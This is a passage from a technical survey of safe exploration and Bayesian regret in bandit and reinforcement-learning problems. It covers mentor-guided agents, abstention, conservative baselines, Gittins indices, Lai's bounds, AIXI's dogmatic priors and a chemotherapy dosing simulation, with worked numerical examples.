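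The proof splits regret into the loss from reaching worse states than the mentor would and the loss from choosing worse actions in the states the agent reaches. Local generalization now also applies to the transition probabilities, so following the mentor's example from a similar state leads to a similar distribution of next states. If an algorithm's total excess risk in the earlier model is at most R, its regret in the MDP is at most about $(T+1)R$. Roughly, the agent leaves the mentor's path with probability R and can then lose up to T.

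Average regret per step and the rate of questions then both fall as

$$T^{-1/(2n+2)}$$

for states described by $n$ numbers, ignoring constants and logarithms. After a million steps this is about 3% for $n=1$ and 53% for $n=10$. With ten numbers, getting down to 10% would take $10^{22}$ steps. Plaut and his co-authors suggest that a set of initial examples could greatly reduce this burden, since the agent would no longer have to cover the whole space with questions. Their agent must also measure exactly how far its current state is from earlier ones, which amounts to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations. No such detector exists yet.

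According to the 2025 paper, Kosoy showed in 2019 that an agent can eventually reach optimal reward, and so outperform its mentor, if there are finitely many states and hypotheses. In these smaller environments, the mentor only has to avoid unsafe actions and have some chance of taking the best one.

### Abstaining when there is no mentor

Liaw and Plaut study an agent that cannot ask for help. In each round it sees an input $x$ and either abstains, for a reward of 0, or commits to an existing policy. Committing brings an average reward of at most 1 but can cause an enormous loss. The policy is known to be beneficial at one familiar input, the origin, and the distance $\|x\|$ measures how unfamiliar an input is. The reward from committing changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. When the agent abstains, it learns nothing about the reward it would have received by committing.

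Their first theorem shows that an agent must look at the input before it experiments. Suppose inputs are at least a distance $r$ away with probability $1/r$, for every $r$ above 1, so that the average distance is infinite. Let the reward from committing be $1-L\|x\|$. An agent that always commits in the first round could have had 0 by abstaining, so its expected regret is at least

$$L\,\mathbb E\|x_1\|-1=\infty$$

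The result also holds if the agent commits only with some fixed probability, or first abstains for a fixed number of rounds. Standard bandit algorithms, which begin by pulling every arm once, therefore have infinite expected regret in this environment. The expected regret is infinite because of extremely rare inputs with extremely large losses. If the average distance were finite, the expected loss from the first commitment would also be finite.

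The second theorem shows that caution can't always save the agent. Let every input lie at distance T from the origin, and consider two equally likely worlds. In the good world committing always brings 1, and in the bad world it brings $1-LT$. Until the agent first commits, everything it sees is the same in both worlds, so its decision whether ever to commit can't depend on which one it is in. If it does commit, half the time it is in the bad world and loses $LT-1$ at once. If it never commits, half the time it is in the good world and loses 1 in each of T rounds. Its average regret is therefore at least the smaller of

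$$\frac{LT-1}{2}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{T}{2}$$

For L = 1 and 1,000 rounds, that is about 500, as in the Heaven or Hell problem. Never committing is the safe choice here, but it gives up half the rewards on average.

Liaw and Plaut's algorithm experiments only where the loss from a mistake is limited. It abstains on any input outside a ball of radius $\ln T$ around the familiar input. It divides the space inside the ball into small cubes and commits in each one until the results show that committing there is harmful. At a million rounds the radius is 13.8, so one mistake inside the ball loses at most about 14L.

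The method assumes that inputs are independent draws from one fixed distribution, that abstaining is always safe, and that the agent knows both L and the amount of noise in the rewards. Regret then grows more slowly than T, but the bound is weak. With one-dimensional inputs, it contains a term of order $T^{2/3}(\ln T)^2$, which is about 1.9 million at a million rounds, ignoring constants, while an agent that always abstained would lose at most one million. Abstaining outside the ball can also add substantial regret. In the example where the distance exceeds $r$ with probability $1/r$, about 7% of the inputs would fall outside.

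Liaw and Plaut note that any error in their model can be repaired if the horizon is long enough. A loss of 1,000 is ruinous over 1,000 rounds but minor over a million. In a trap, by contrast, a longer horizon only increases the agent's loss.

### Exploring from a safe baseline

An agent can ration its experiments if it has a fallback with known performance. Suppose the standard treatment cures 60% of patients, and a hospital requires that every patient have at least a 54% chance of being cured, measured before treatments are assigned. Even if a new treatment might cure nobody, a doctor can give it to a random 10% of patients, because $0.9\times0.6=0.54$. Once results show that it cures at least 40%, she can raise the share to 30%. If the hospital required a 60% chance, she could never test the new treatment.

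Problems in which reward must stay above a baseline are called *conservative bandits*, after a 2016 paper by Wu and colleagues. Liaw and Plaut observe that work on these problems generally assumes that the harm from any single step is bounded and that the agent knows a baseline that satisfies the requirement by some margin.

*Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Zuo and Stradi, 2026) determines how much a small safety margin adds to regret. An agent plays T episodes and, with high probability, must keep its expected cost below a threshold in every episode. It starts with a known safe policy whose expected cost is below the threshold by a margin $d$. The largest margin that any policy could achieve is ρ, which the agent doesn't know. An adversary may change the losses from episode to episode, but the expected costs stay fixed.

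To stay safe, the agent mixes each untested policy with the baseline. Say that the threshold is 0.5, the baseline costs 0.49, and the untested policy might cost as much as 1. The agent can then run the untested policy in only 2% of episodes. With a baseline that costs 0.4, it could do so in 17%. Zuo and Stradi's algorithm therefore first looks for a safer baseline, with a margin of at least $\rho/2$, and uses that one to reduce its losses. Its regret is of order

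$$\frac{\sqrt T}{\rho}+\frac{1}{d\rho}$$

up to logarithms and factors for the size of the environment. They also prove a lower bound with the same dependence on T, $d$ and ρ. For a million episodes, ρ = 0.1 and $d$ = 0.001, both terms are about 10,000. A method that keeps using the original baseline has a bound of order $\sqrt T/d$, which is a million here and guarantees nothing.

The second term is the extra regret from starting with a baseline that has a small safety margin. To show that it is unavoidable, Zuo and Stradi compare two worlds in which two attractive actions swap their costs. A policy that is safe in both worlds can give these actions a total probability of only about $d/\rho$, and each use provides evidence of order $\rho^2$. The agent therefore gains evidence of order $d\rho$ per episode and needs about $1/(d\rho)$ episodes to tell the worlds apart. Until then, it incurs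 a fixed amount of regret in each episode. The resulting total doesn't grow with T, but it grows without bound as the margin shrinks to zero.

The first term arises because an attractive action might be exactly at the threshold or exceed it by about $1/\sqrt T$. The agent can't tell which within T episodes, so it has to keep mixing the action with safer, less rewarding ones.

These "hard" constraints apply to expected costs, and the environment resets after every episode. They don't rule out a disaster in a single run. If an untested action is fatal, a policy that takes it 1% of the time still has a 1% chance of dying.

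### What can take the place of a trial

| Source of knowledge | What it supplies | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Similar cases | A limit on how bad an untried case can be | Consequences change gradually, and the agent can measure similarity |
| A mentor | A safe action the agent need not discover itself | She is available, nearly always safe, and follows a policy simple enough to learn |
| A safe fallback | Something to do while unsure, and a way to ration trials | It really is safe, and trials can do only limited harm |
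| A model | A forecast for untried actions | The forecast is right where the agent has no data |

The first three are weak on their own. In the construction with sections, catastrophe was nearly certain when the agent could generalize between similar cases but asked a mentor too few questions. A mentor isn't enough without local generalization either. Plaut, Zhu and Russell show that if every departure from the mentor's policy may be fatal, an agent that rarely asks for help can't avoid catastrophe, even when the policy comes from a simple class. In Liaw and Plaut's second theorem, the agent has both a safe fallback and a smooth reward, but neither helps because every input is too far from the familiar one.

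An accurate model could solve the Heaven or Hell problem, because the doctor would then know which drug is deadly. Some methods give the agent the exact safety rule in advance. Others let it practise in a simulator, as developers of self-driving cars do, or allow only actions from which it can probably return. A Bayesian agent can build its own model, but its prior must include the true environment or a good approximation, and it must be able to compute its updated beliefs.

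Some of this knowledge can come from records of other agents' experience. Plaut, Zhu and Russell describe a method by Grinsztajn and colleagues that learns which steps are irreversible from the order in which states occur. If one state always comes before another in the records, the agent infers that it can't get back from the second to the first. An agent could learn this way that breaking a glass is permanent without breaking one itself, as long as the records include broken glasses. There are no such records for a drug that nobody has taken, so the doctor has to rely on what she knows about similar drugs or how the drug works.

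## What exploration costs an agent with a correct prior

Before anyone has taken a new drug, a doctor can estimate from similar drugs how likely it is to work. Her prior is *correct* if environments arise with the probabilities she gives them, so that 30% of the drugs she gives a 30% chance of working do work. Even with a correct prior, she doesn't know whether this particular drug works.

For an agent with a correct prior, the cost of exploration can mean a loss relative to the oracle, which knows the environment, or a loss relative to the best policy available to an agent that doesn't. Bayesian regret is the sum of the two:

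$$\text{regret}=\big(V_{\text{oracle}}-V_{\text{Bayes}}\big)+\big(V_{\text{Bayes}}-V_{\text{agent}}\big)$$

The three values are the expected total rewards of the oracle, the Bayes-optimal agent and the agent itself, averaged over the prior. The first bracket is the expected reward gained by knowing the environment in advance, and no policy can reduce it. The second is the loss from making poor use of the prior and the data, which is zero by definition for the Bayes-optimal agent.

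### One test of an unknown arm

Suppose one arm always pays 0.5. Another has a 0.3 probability of being an arm that always pays 1, and otherwise it always pays 0, so a single pull reveals which.

An agent that tries the unknown arm first loses 0.5 in that round with probability 0.7 and then always pulls the better arm, so its expected regret is 0.35 at any horizon. An agent that never tries the unknown arm loses 0.5 in every round with probability 0.3, so its expected regret is 0.15T. That is 0.30 over two rounds and 0.45 over three, so exploring first gives lower expected regret when T ≥ 3.

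Over 1,000 rounds, the exploring agent earns an average total reward of 649.65, compared with 650 for the oracle and 500 for the agent that never explores. The test lowers the expected reward of the first round by 0.2 but raises the expected total by almost 150. The exploring agent therefore has an expected regret of 0.35 relative to the oracle, even though it follows the best policy available to it.

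Regret stays constant here because the payoffs have no noise. *Bayesian Exploration* (Mansour, Slivkins and colleagues, 2016) finds the same pattern in a harder setting, where a navigation app can recommend routes but drivers follow them only if it is in their own interest. Regret relative to the best policy under that constraint is constant if payoffs are deterministic and logarithmic if they are noisy.

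### Planning over beliefs

When results are noisy, the agent has to decide after each one whether another test is worthwhile. The Bayes-optimal agent does this by treating its own beliefs as the state of an MDP. If a doctor starts out believing that all cure rates are equally likely, her beliefs about two treatments depend only on four counts, the cures and failures for each. Each patient's result raises one of these counts by one. She can find the best choice for every possible set of counts by working backwards from the last patient, who should get the treatment with the higher expected cure rate.

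With 1,000 patients, there are about 42 billion possible records for two treatments and about $5\times10^{41}$ for ten. In *On Bayesian index policies for sequential resource allocation*, Kaufmann (2016) computed the optimal policy for two arms only up to a horizon of 70.

### The Gittins index

In 1979 John Gittins proved that, under certain conditions, this calculation splits into a separate one for each arm. The *Gittins index* of an arm is the highest fee per pull, λ, at which the arm is still worth playing if the agent can stop for good at any time.

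Take the unknown arm from the example, with $r$ rounds left. With probability 0.7 the agent pays the fee once, gets nothing and stops. With probability 0.3 it gains $1-\lambda$ in every round. The two balance when

$$0.3\,r\,(1-\lambda)=0.7\,\lambda,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \lambda=\frac{0.3\,r}{0.3\,r+0.7}$$

| Rounds left | Expected reward of the next pull | Index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
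| 2 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 0.30 | 0.98 |

The difference between the last two columns is the value of the information from the next pull, expressed as a fee per round. The index rises above 0.5, the reward of the known arm, when three rounds are left, which agrees with the earlier calculation.

Gittins's theorem applies to an agent that discounts future rewards by a factor γ per round and has no final round. The effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ then replaces $r$ in the formula for the unknown arm, so the agent explores if γ is above 4/7. Under the theorem, always pulling the arm with the highest index is Bayes-optimal, provided that the arms are independent and an arm doesn't change while the agent pulls others. A doctor with ten treatments can therefore compute an index for each treatment separately instead of solving a much larger problem that covers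 all ten.

Discounting matters because it gives the future the same weight relative to the present in every round, so an arm's index changes only when the agent pulls that arm. With a fixed horizon, every round spent on one arm leaves less time to use what the agent might learn from another. Kaufmann cites a proof that no index policy is optimal in general with a fixed horizon. Still, in Kaufmann's simulations with horizons up to 70, the finite-horizon index had average regret very close to the optimum.

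For long horizons, the finite-horizon index of arm $a$ is approximately the highest average $q$ that satisfies

$$N_a\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat\mu_a,q)\le\ln\frac{T-t}{N_a}$$

This is the kl-UCB rule with $\ln t$ replaced by a term that shrinks as the agent tests the arm and as the end approaches. In the doctor's earlier record, A has cured 20 of 40 patients and B has cured 96 of 160. With 800 patients left, A's index is about 0.69 and B's is about 0.67, so the next patient gets A. Under kl-UCB the indices were 0.74 and 0.72. Near the end of the trial both bonuses almost disappear, so the next patient would get B, which has the better record.

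Independence is often the harder condition to meet. In hiring, an example from Francetich and Kreps's *Choosing a Good Toolkit II* (2023), one candidate's performance may be evidence about others with similar qualifications, and two teams may share members. The Gittins solution doesn't apply to such problems, and Francetich and Kreps expect people who face them to use rules of thumb.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that exactly one of 100 treatments works and a blood test reveals which one, but a patient who takes the test can't be treated. The test never cures anyone, so its own index is zero. Yet giving it to the first patient loses one cure, while trying the treatments one by one loses 49.5 on average.

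### Why near-ties add a logarithm

On a fixed problem, regret need only grow like ln T. Averaged over a smooth prior, it must grow faster. Lai (1987), in *Adaptive Treatment Allocation and the Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, proved that Bayesian regret then grows at least as fast as the square of ln T, and gave policies that attain this rate. In Kaufmann's slightly more general version, every policy satisfies

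$$\liminf_{T\to\infty}\frac{R_{\text{Bayes}}(T)}{(\ln T)^2}\;\ge\;\frac12\sum_{a=1}^{K}\mathbb E\big[h_a(\theta_a^*)\big]$$

For treatments that cure or fail, θ is the log-odds of a cure, $h_a$ is the prior density of θ for arm $a$, and $\theta_a^*$ is the highest θ among the other arms. Each term measures how likely arm $a$ is to be almost tied with the best of the others. The theorem requires independent priors with positive densities and a finite right-hand side. It doesn't require the policy to be consistent, because a policy that does badly in some worlds has worse average regret.

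The extra logarithm comes from cases where the two treatments have nearly equal cure rates. Suppose all cure rates are equally likely for both treatments. The gap between them then has about a 9% chance of being between 5 and 10 percentage points, and about a 1% chance of being between 0.5 and 1 point. For a million patients and a best treatment that cures 60%, the Lai–Robbins formula gives a regret of 68 at a gap of ten points and 665 at a gap of one point. The smaller gaps are about a tenth as likely but cause about ten times as much regret, so both ranges add about the same amount to the average regret.

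Every halving of the gap therefore adds an amount proportional to ln T, until the gap is about $1/\sqrt T$ and the agent can no longer detect it. For a million patients that limit is a tenth of a point, about ten halvings below the largest possible gap. The number of halvings also grows like ln T, which gives the square. (Less confidence is enough at small gaps, which halves the total but leaves the rate unchanged.)

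All gaps below the limit together add only about one lost cure, because a wrong choice there loses so little. *Short-lived High-volume Multi-A(rmed)/B(andits) Testing* (2023) points out that averaging the usual gap-dependent upper bound over a prior gives infinity. That calculation continues the halvings forever and ignores that an agent can't lose more than the gap in each round.

For two treatments with uniform priors, the theorem's formula gives a regret of $(\ln T)^2/6$, or about 32 lost cures among a million patients. Kaufmann states a constant twice as large for this case, which doesn't follow from the formula. In her simulations with 5 to 20 arms and up to 20,000 rounds, the Bayesian regret of several algorithms rose in proportion to $(\ln T)^2$, apart from an additive constant.

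A prior that excludes near-ties removes the extra logarithm, and some priors remove both.

| What the doctor knows in advance | Growth of the lowest Bayesian regret |
|---|---|
| One treatment cures 60% and the other 50%, but not which is which | Constant, about 5 cures |
| B cures 60%, and A cures either 50% or 70% | $\ln T$ |
| Each treatment may have any cure rate | $(\ln T)^2$ |
| The prior is the hardest one for each horizon | $\sqrt T$ |

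In the first row, patients on either treatment provide evidence about which is better, so the doctor never has to give the one that looks worse. In the second row, only patients on A provide this evidence.

The last row reflects a theorem in *On Bits and Bandits* (2024) that Bayesian regret under the worst possible prior equals minimax regret. This is compatible with Lai's result because the worst prior concentrates on the hardest gap for each horizon T. That gap shrinks as T grows, so a fixed smooth prior puts less and less probability on gaps that small.

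### Bounds at finite horizons

Lai's bounds are asymptotic, and for decades the bounds for finite horizons were only of order $\sqrt T$, up to logarithms. Atsidakou, Kveton and colleagues (2023), in *Finite-Time Logarithmic Bayes Regret Upper Bounds*, proved the first logarithmic ones. Their algorithm, BayesUCB, computes each arm's upper confidence bound from the agent's current beliefs. For normally distributed rewards with standard deviation σ, and a normal prior with standard deviation $\sigma_0$ for each average, it pulls an arm with gap Δ at most

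$$\frac{8\sigma^2\ln(1/\delta)}{\Delta^2}-\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma_0^2}$$

times while its confidence intervals hold. Each interval fails with a probability of order δ, usually set to $1/T$. The second term is the number of pulls that the prior replaces. With σ = 0.5 and $\sigma_0$ = 0.1, knowing the prior is worth 25 pulls of each arm.

One of their bounds is of order $c\ln T$, where $c$ contains the average of $1/\Delta$ over the prior, with gaps below $1/T$ counted as $1/T$. Under a smooth prior this average itself grows like $\ln T$, so the bound grows like $(\ln T)^2$, consistent with Lai's lower bound. Their other bound is explicitly of order $(\ln T)^2$ and matches Lai's up to a constant factor.

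A saving of 25 pulls becomes negligible in the limit, so UCB1, the standard UCB rule, also attains Lai's rate even though it ignores the prior. But the prior can matter a lot at practical horizons. In simulations with 1,000 rounds, BayesUCB had lower regret than UCB1 in every experiment, and its advantage grew as the prior became narrower. If the prior is narrow enough, BayesUCB's regret bound is constant, while the bound for UCB1 remains logarithmic.

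Atsidakou and colleagues noted that no logarithmic lower bounds existed for finite horizons. A later result gives a finite-horizon lower bound for a different setting, in which an action is a point in a ball of radius $r$ and its reward depends linearly on $d$ unknown weights. *Prior Diffusiveness and Regret in the Linear-Gaussian Bandit* (2026) proves that Thompson sampling has Bayesian regret of order

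$$d\,r\sqrt{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_0)}+\sigma d\sqrt T$$

up to logarithms, where $\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_0)$ is the total prior variance of the weights. The first term is a *burn-in cost*, which the agent pays early on, before data outweigh the prior, and the paper's lower bound shows that it is unavoidable. With ten weights of variance 1 and $r$ = 1, it is about 32, ignoring constants. The second term depends on the noise and not on the prior. It grows like $\sqrt T$ because there are always other actions arbitrarily close to the best one.

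### Settling on the worse arm forever

A discounting agent may rationally stop exploring before it knows which arm is better. Economists have studied this since Rothschild's *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (1974), which considers a seller who doesn't know how demand depends on price. Rothschild proved that a seller who follows the optimal policy has a positive probability of settling permanently on the worse of two prices.

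Suppose a seller earns $1 from every customer at her usual price. At a higher price she would earn $4 from each buyer, but either half of her customers would buy or none would. She considers both equally likely, and she values income from each customer at 99% of income from the one before. A single sale at the higher price would prove that it is better, since it would then earn an average of $2 per customer. Each refusal halves the odds that the higher price is better.

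After five refusals in a row, the probability that the higher price is better is 1/33. If she tries it on one more customer, she gives up $1 for an expected $0.06 in immediate income. But she also has a 1 in 66 chance of a sale, which would raise her later income by a discounted total of $99. That chance is worth $1.50, so the test is worthwhile. After six refusals, the probability is 1/65 and the two amounts fall to $0.03 and $0.76. Together they are less than the $1 she would give up, so she returns to the usual price. Customers buy at that price whether or not the higher price is better, so she learns nothing more and never tries the higher price again.

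If the higher price is better, six refusals in a row have a probability of 1/64. More patient sellers make this mistake less often:

| Value of income from the next customer | Refusals before she gives up | Chance of giving up on a better price |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3 | 12.5% |
| 99% | 6 | 1.6% |
| 99.9% | 9 | 0.2% |

Her beliefs are accurate throughout. Of all the sellers who stop after six refusals, one in 65 has given up the better price, which matches the probability each of them assigns to having made that mistake. None of them could do better on average by continuing, because the expected gain from finding the few mistakes is smaller than the cost of the extra tests.

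The seller's policy isn't consistent, so the Lai–Robbins theorem doesn't apply to it. If the higher price is better, she has a 1/64 chance of losing an average of $1 per customer forever, so her undiscounted regret grows in proportion to T. An agent that valued all T customers equally would run more tests as T grew.

Incomplete learning also occurs outside the two-price problem. Easley and Kiefer (1988) show in *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters* that a discounting agent's beliefs converge under general conditions, but not necessarily to the truth. They also show that complete learning is optimal in some problems. Brezzi and Lai (2000) extend Rothschild's result to more general bandits in *Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation*. Learning can also be limited because customers respond to it. In *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers*, a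 buyer's decision can reveal how much he would pay later, and the seller often does best to charge a price at which that decision reveals nothing useful.

### When the prior is not correct

Defending the seller's policy requires her to be right that half of such prices are better. If nine in ten were better, she would still give up after six refusals, but one in eight sellers who gave up would be abandoning a better price. More tests would then raise her expected income.

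The same difficulty affects AIXI, an idealised agent proposed by Marcus Hutter that no real computer could run. AIXI is Bayes-optimal for a prior over all environments that a computer program can simulate. The prior gives each environment a weight of about $2^{-k}$, where $k$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. Every computable environment therefore has a positive probability, but this is much weaker than the prior being correct, because environments may not arise with these probabilities.

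If the true environment has a positive weight, AIXI's predictions become accurate for the actions it takes, but not necessarily for other actions. Laurent Orseau proved that AIXI is not asymptotically optimal, because in some computable environments it stops exploring too early and never does as well as the best policy from its current position. Like the seller, AIXI stops exploring once the expected value of more information is less than the reward it would give up to get it, even if the neglected action is better. This doesn't contradict Bayes-optimality, which concerns average performance over the prior and doesn't guarantee good performance in any one environment.

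Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that, for any computable policy, there is a prior under which AIXI follows that policy for as long as it expects more than some small reward from it. They construct this *dogmatic prior* by choosing a programming language that gives very short programs, and therefore high prior weight, to environments in which the policy is safe and any departure from it leads to zero reward forever. The policy can be a poor one, such as doing nothing, provided that it keeps earning more than that small reward.

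Suppose a doctor gives every patient treatment B, which cures 60%. She is 99% sure that if she ever gives treatment A, no patient will be cured again, whatever she does. She gives the remaining 1% probability to A curing 70%. She therefore expects to cure 60% of patients if she stays with B and at most 0.7% if she switches to A, so she never gives A. Under both hypotheses, B cures 60% as long as she has never given A, so she is still 99% sure after a million patients. If she only had to predict the results of someone else's choices, she could learn that she was wrong from a single patient given A.

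If 99 in 100 such worlds really were like this, the doctor would be right to avoid A. Her policy is a mistake only if her prior is wrong, and she can't learn from her own results whether it is.

An agent can escape a dogmatic prior if it explores more than the Bayes-optimal policy for that prior does. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), describes two such agents. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp adds periods of deliberate exploration to a Bayes-optimal policy, and its average shortfall from the best policy tends to zero. The other agent uses Thompson sampling. It draws an environment from its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, then draws again. Leike proves that its expected shortfall also tends to zero. If the drawn environment predicts more reward than the true one gives, the lower rewards reduce the agent's belief in it.

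With Thompson sampling, the doctor would draw the world where A is harmless about once in 100 draws and then give A. If A really is harmless, her first cure afterwards disproves the dogma. If A is the disaster she feared, she will eventually cause it with probability 1, because her results with B never reduce the 1% chance of trying A. The Bayes-optimal doctor would never have caused that disaster.

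## What exploration costs an agent with a nearly correct world model

Agents usually know a good deal about their environment before they act, though some of what they believe is wrong. A doctor has read about similar drugs, an engineer has a simulator, and a shop has last year's sales figures. The agent's *world model* is its representation, based on such knowledge, of how the environment responds to actions. How much exploration the model saves depends on which other possible environments it excludes, and on whether excluding them is correct.

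### Fewer rival worlds

The Lai–Robbins theorem assumes that any worse arm could turn out to be the best while every other arm stays the same. An agent that knows how the arms are related can exclude many such worlds. Graves and Lai extended the theorem to this case in 1997, and Degenne, Shao and Koolen (2020), in *Structure Adaptive Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits*, write the result as an optimisation problem. For large T, the regret of a consistent policy is at least about ln T times

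$$\min_{c\ge0}\ \sum_a c_a\Delta_a\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_a c_a\,\mathrm{KL}(\nu_a,\nu'_a)\ge1\ \text{ for every rival world }\nu'$$

Here the agent pulls arm $a$ about $c_a\ln T$ times. A rival world is one that fits everything the agent knows but has a different best arm. The agent needs about $\ln T$ nats of evidence against each rival world, and the minimum is the lowest regret at which it can gather that evidence. If the arms are unrelated, each worse arm has a rival world in which only that arm changes, and the formula reduces to the Lai–Robbins bound.

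Suppose treatment B cures 60% of patients, and another drug comes in three doses that each cure 50%. If the doses were unrelated, the doctor would have to test each one separately, and her total regret over T patients would be at least about 14.7 ln T. Suppose instead she knows that the cure rates of neighbouring doses differ by at most one percentage point. The middle dose can then cure 60% only if the other two cure at least 59%, so a patient on any dose provides evidence about all three. The bound falls to about 6.0 ln T. For a million patients, this lowers the bound from about 203 lost cures to 83.

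*Lipschitz Bandits* (Magureanu, Combes and Proutiere, 2014) studies arms on a line whose average rewards can change only by a limited amount per unit of distance. The most confusing rival world raises one arm to the level of the best and raises its neighbours only as far as the limit requires. The regret of the paper's algorithm, OSLB, can be brought as close as desired to the resulting lower bound. OSLB repeatedly solves the optimisation problem that defines the bound, using estimated averages, and tests arms according to the solution.

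The saving may take a long time to appear. In experiments by Degenne and colleagues, an algorithm that exploited known structure had about the same regret as UCB up to a time that depended on the problem, after which its regret grew more slowly.

### When the bound disappears

Pulling the best arm gives the agent evidence without adding regret. If the best arm's results would differ by at least some minimum amount in every rival world, the agent can reject all of those worlds while it exploits, and the logarithmic bound falls to zero.

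*Bounded regret in stochastic multi-armed bandits* (Bubeck, Perchet and Rigollet, 2013) considers an agent that knows the average reward of the best arm and a minimum gap between that arm and the others, but not which arm is best. The paper constructs a policy for this agent whose regret stays below a constant at every horizon.

In the previous section, regret stayed constant when the doctor knew that one treatment cures 60% of patients and the other 50%. Regret also stays constant if she knows only that one cures 60% and the other at most 50%. If B is the better treatment, it cures at most 50% in every rival world where A is better, so each patient on B provides, on average, at least 0.02 nats of evidence against those worlds.

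If the doctor knows only that the treatments' cure rates differ by at least ten points (the minimum gap), A might still cure 70% of patients, so she has to keep testing it and her regret grows logarithmically. If she also knows the best treatment's cure rate, she can tell when to stop searching.

### Knowing which action is probably best

Often an agent can't exclude any action but considers some much likelier than others to be the best. The *entropy* of the best action measures the remaining uncertainty. If $p_a$ is the prior probability that arm $a$ is the best, the entropy is

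$$H=-\sum_a p_a\ln p_a$$

It is zero when the agent knows the best arm and ln K when all K arms are equally likely. Russo and Van Roy (2016), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling*, proved that with a correct prior and rewards between 0 and 1, Thompson sampling has Bayesian regret of at most

$$\sqrt{\tfrac12\,K\,H\,T}$$

The proof relates the regret in each round to what the agent learns. Let $r_t$ be the expected regret in round $t$ and $g_t$ the expected fall in entropy. Under Thompson sampling, $r_t^2$ is at most $\tfrac12Kg_t$, so a round with high expected regret must also be informative. The total fall in entropy can't exceed H, so the squares add up to at most $\tfrac12KH$. For a given sum of squares, total regret is highest when every round has the same regret, which gives the formula. *Leveraging priors on distribution functions for multi-arm bandits* (Vashishtha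 and Maillard, 2025) extends the argument to a method that doesn't need to assume a particular shape for the reward distributions. Its bound uses ln K, the largest possible entropy, in place of H.

With ten equally likely treatments and a million patients, the entropy is 2.30 nats and the bound is about 3,400 lost cures. If a doctor is 99.75% sure which treatment is best and divides the rest of the probability equally among the others, the entropy is about 0.023 nats. That is 99% lower, but the bound falls only tenfold, to about 340.

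The square root appears because the hardest problem changes as the agent becomes more confident. Suppose there is a 0.25% chance that one of the nine other treatments is better than her favourite by six percentage points. If she ignores this possibility, she loses 0.0025 × 0.06 × 1,000,000 = 150 cures on average. To check it, she needs to test each of the nine on about 280 patients, and if those treatments are six points worse than her favourite, testing also loses her about 150 cures. With 25% doubt, the two losses are equal at a gap of 0.6 points, where each is about 1,500 cures. When her doubt falls by a factor of 100, the hardest gap, where the two losses are equal, becomes ten times as large, so her loss falls only by a factor of ten.

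The reduction in time is greater. The formula guarantees an average loss of at most one cure per 100 patients after about 115,000 patients with the full entropy, and after about 1,150 with 1% of it.

Entropy can overstate how much regret an agent will incur, because it doesn't depend on the gaps between the actions' expected rewards. If ten treatments have almost identical cure rates, a doctor may have no idea which is best, but any of them will cure almost as many patients as the best one.

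With a continuous range of actions, even an excellent prior may barely reduce long-run regret. In the earlier problem, an action is a point in a ball and its reward depends on $d$ unknown weights. According to *Prior Diffusiveness and Regret in the Linear-Gaussian Bandit*, the uncertainty of the prior only adds a burn-in term to the long-run regret, whereas in previous bounds it multiplied the long-run term. With ten weights, a ball of radius 1, noise with standard deviation 1 and a million rounds, reducing the prior standard deviation of each weight from 1 to 0.1 lowers the burn-in term from about 32 to 3, ignoring constants. The lower bound for long-run regret only falls from about 7,150 to 6,870, because an agent that knows the weights to within 0.1 still needs a lot of noisy data to find the exact best point.

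### How much a mechanistic model is worth

These bounds take the agent's initial knowledge as given. Shufaro, Benor and Mannor (2026), in *The Value of Mechanistic Priors in Sequential Decision Making*, ask how much knowledge a particular scientific model supplies. They define its *mechanistic information* as the mutual information between the action that the model recommends and the action that is really best:

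$$R_{\text{mech}}=I(\pi^*;\hat\pi)$$

The recommendation $\hat\pi$ lowers the entropy of the best action $\pi^*$ by $R_{\text{mech}}$ on average. The *residual entropy*, $H_{\text{mech}}=H-R_{\text{mech}}$, is what the agent still has to learn by acting.

A model's accuracy is a poor guide to how much mechanistic information it contains. A model that overestimates the benefit of every dose by the same amount still recommends the right one, while a more accurate model may rank two neighbouring doses in the wrong order. A model that recommends the same dose to everyone contains no mechanistic information, however well it predicts the average patient's response.

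If Thompson sampling starts from the probabilities that remain after the recommendation, its Bayesian regret over N rounds is at most of order $\sqrt{KNH_{\text{mech}}}$. For every algorithm there is also a prior under which its regret is at least of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{KNH_{\text{mech}}}{\ln K}}$$

The upper bound comes from substituting the residual entropy into Russo and Van Roy's theorem, and the lower bound comes from substituting it into a result from *On Bits and Bandits*. The lower bound also assumes that the algorithm hasn't yet settled on the best action. The two rates differ by a factor of $\sqrt{\ln K}$, or 1.44 for eight doses.

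Shufaro and colleagues apply the theory to 5-fluorouracil, a chemotherapy drug for colorectal cancer. Doctors usually set the dose by body surface area, but patients clear the drug from their blood at very different rates. In a German study of 434 patients dosed this way, only about 20% had drug exposure in the target range.

The theory gives a limit on the model's value before any treatment starts. If a blood measurement estimates a patient's clearance with error $\sigma_\nu$, and clearance varies between patients with standard deviation $\sigma_h$, the mechanistic information is at most

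$$\tfrac12\ln\left(1+\frac{\sigma_h^2}{\sigma_\nu^2}\right)$$

Published data give 0.316 for the variation and about 0.165 for the error, both on a logarithmic scale, so the model can provide at most 0.77 nats of information. With eight equally likely doses, the entropy is 2.08 nats, which leaves at least 1.31 nats for the agent to learn. By the same reasoning, a model with an error above 0.49 couldn't meet the information target for saving even one treatment cycle out of 12. According to the paper, though, a difference of one cycle is too small for its bounds to resolve.

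### The chemotherapy simulation

The 10,000 simulated patients followed a detailed published model of how the drug moves through the blood and tissues. The agent used a simpler model, fitted to 2,000 other simulated patients. Each patient had one initial cycle with a blood test, followed by 11 scored cycles in which the agent chose among eight doses and learned only whether drug exposure was in the target range. Regret is the expected number of on-target cycles lost compared with giving the patient's best dose.

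| Method | Regret over 11 cycles |
|---|---|
| Thompson sampling without the model | 3.07 |
| Standard dosing by body surface area | 2.97 |
| The model's recommendation, never revised | 1.83 |
| Thompson sampling with the model as prior | 1.66 |

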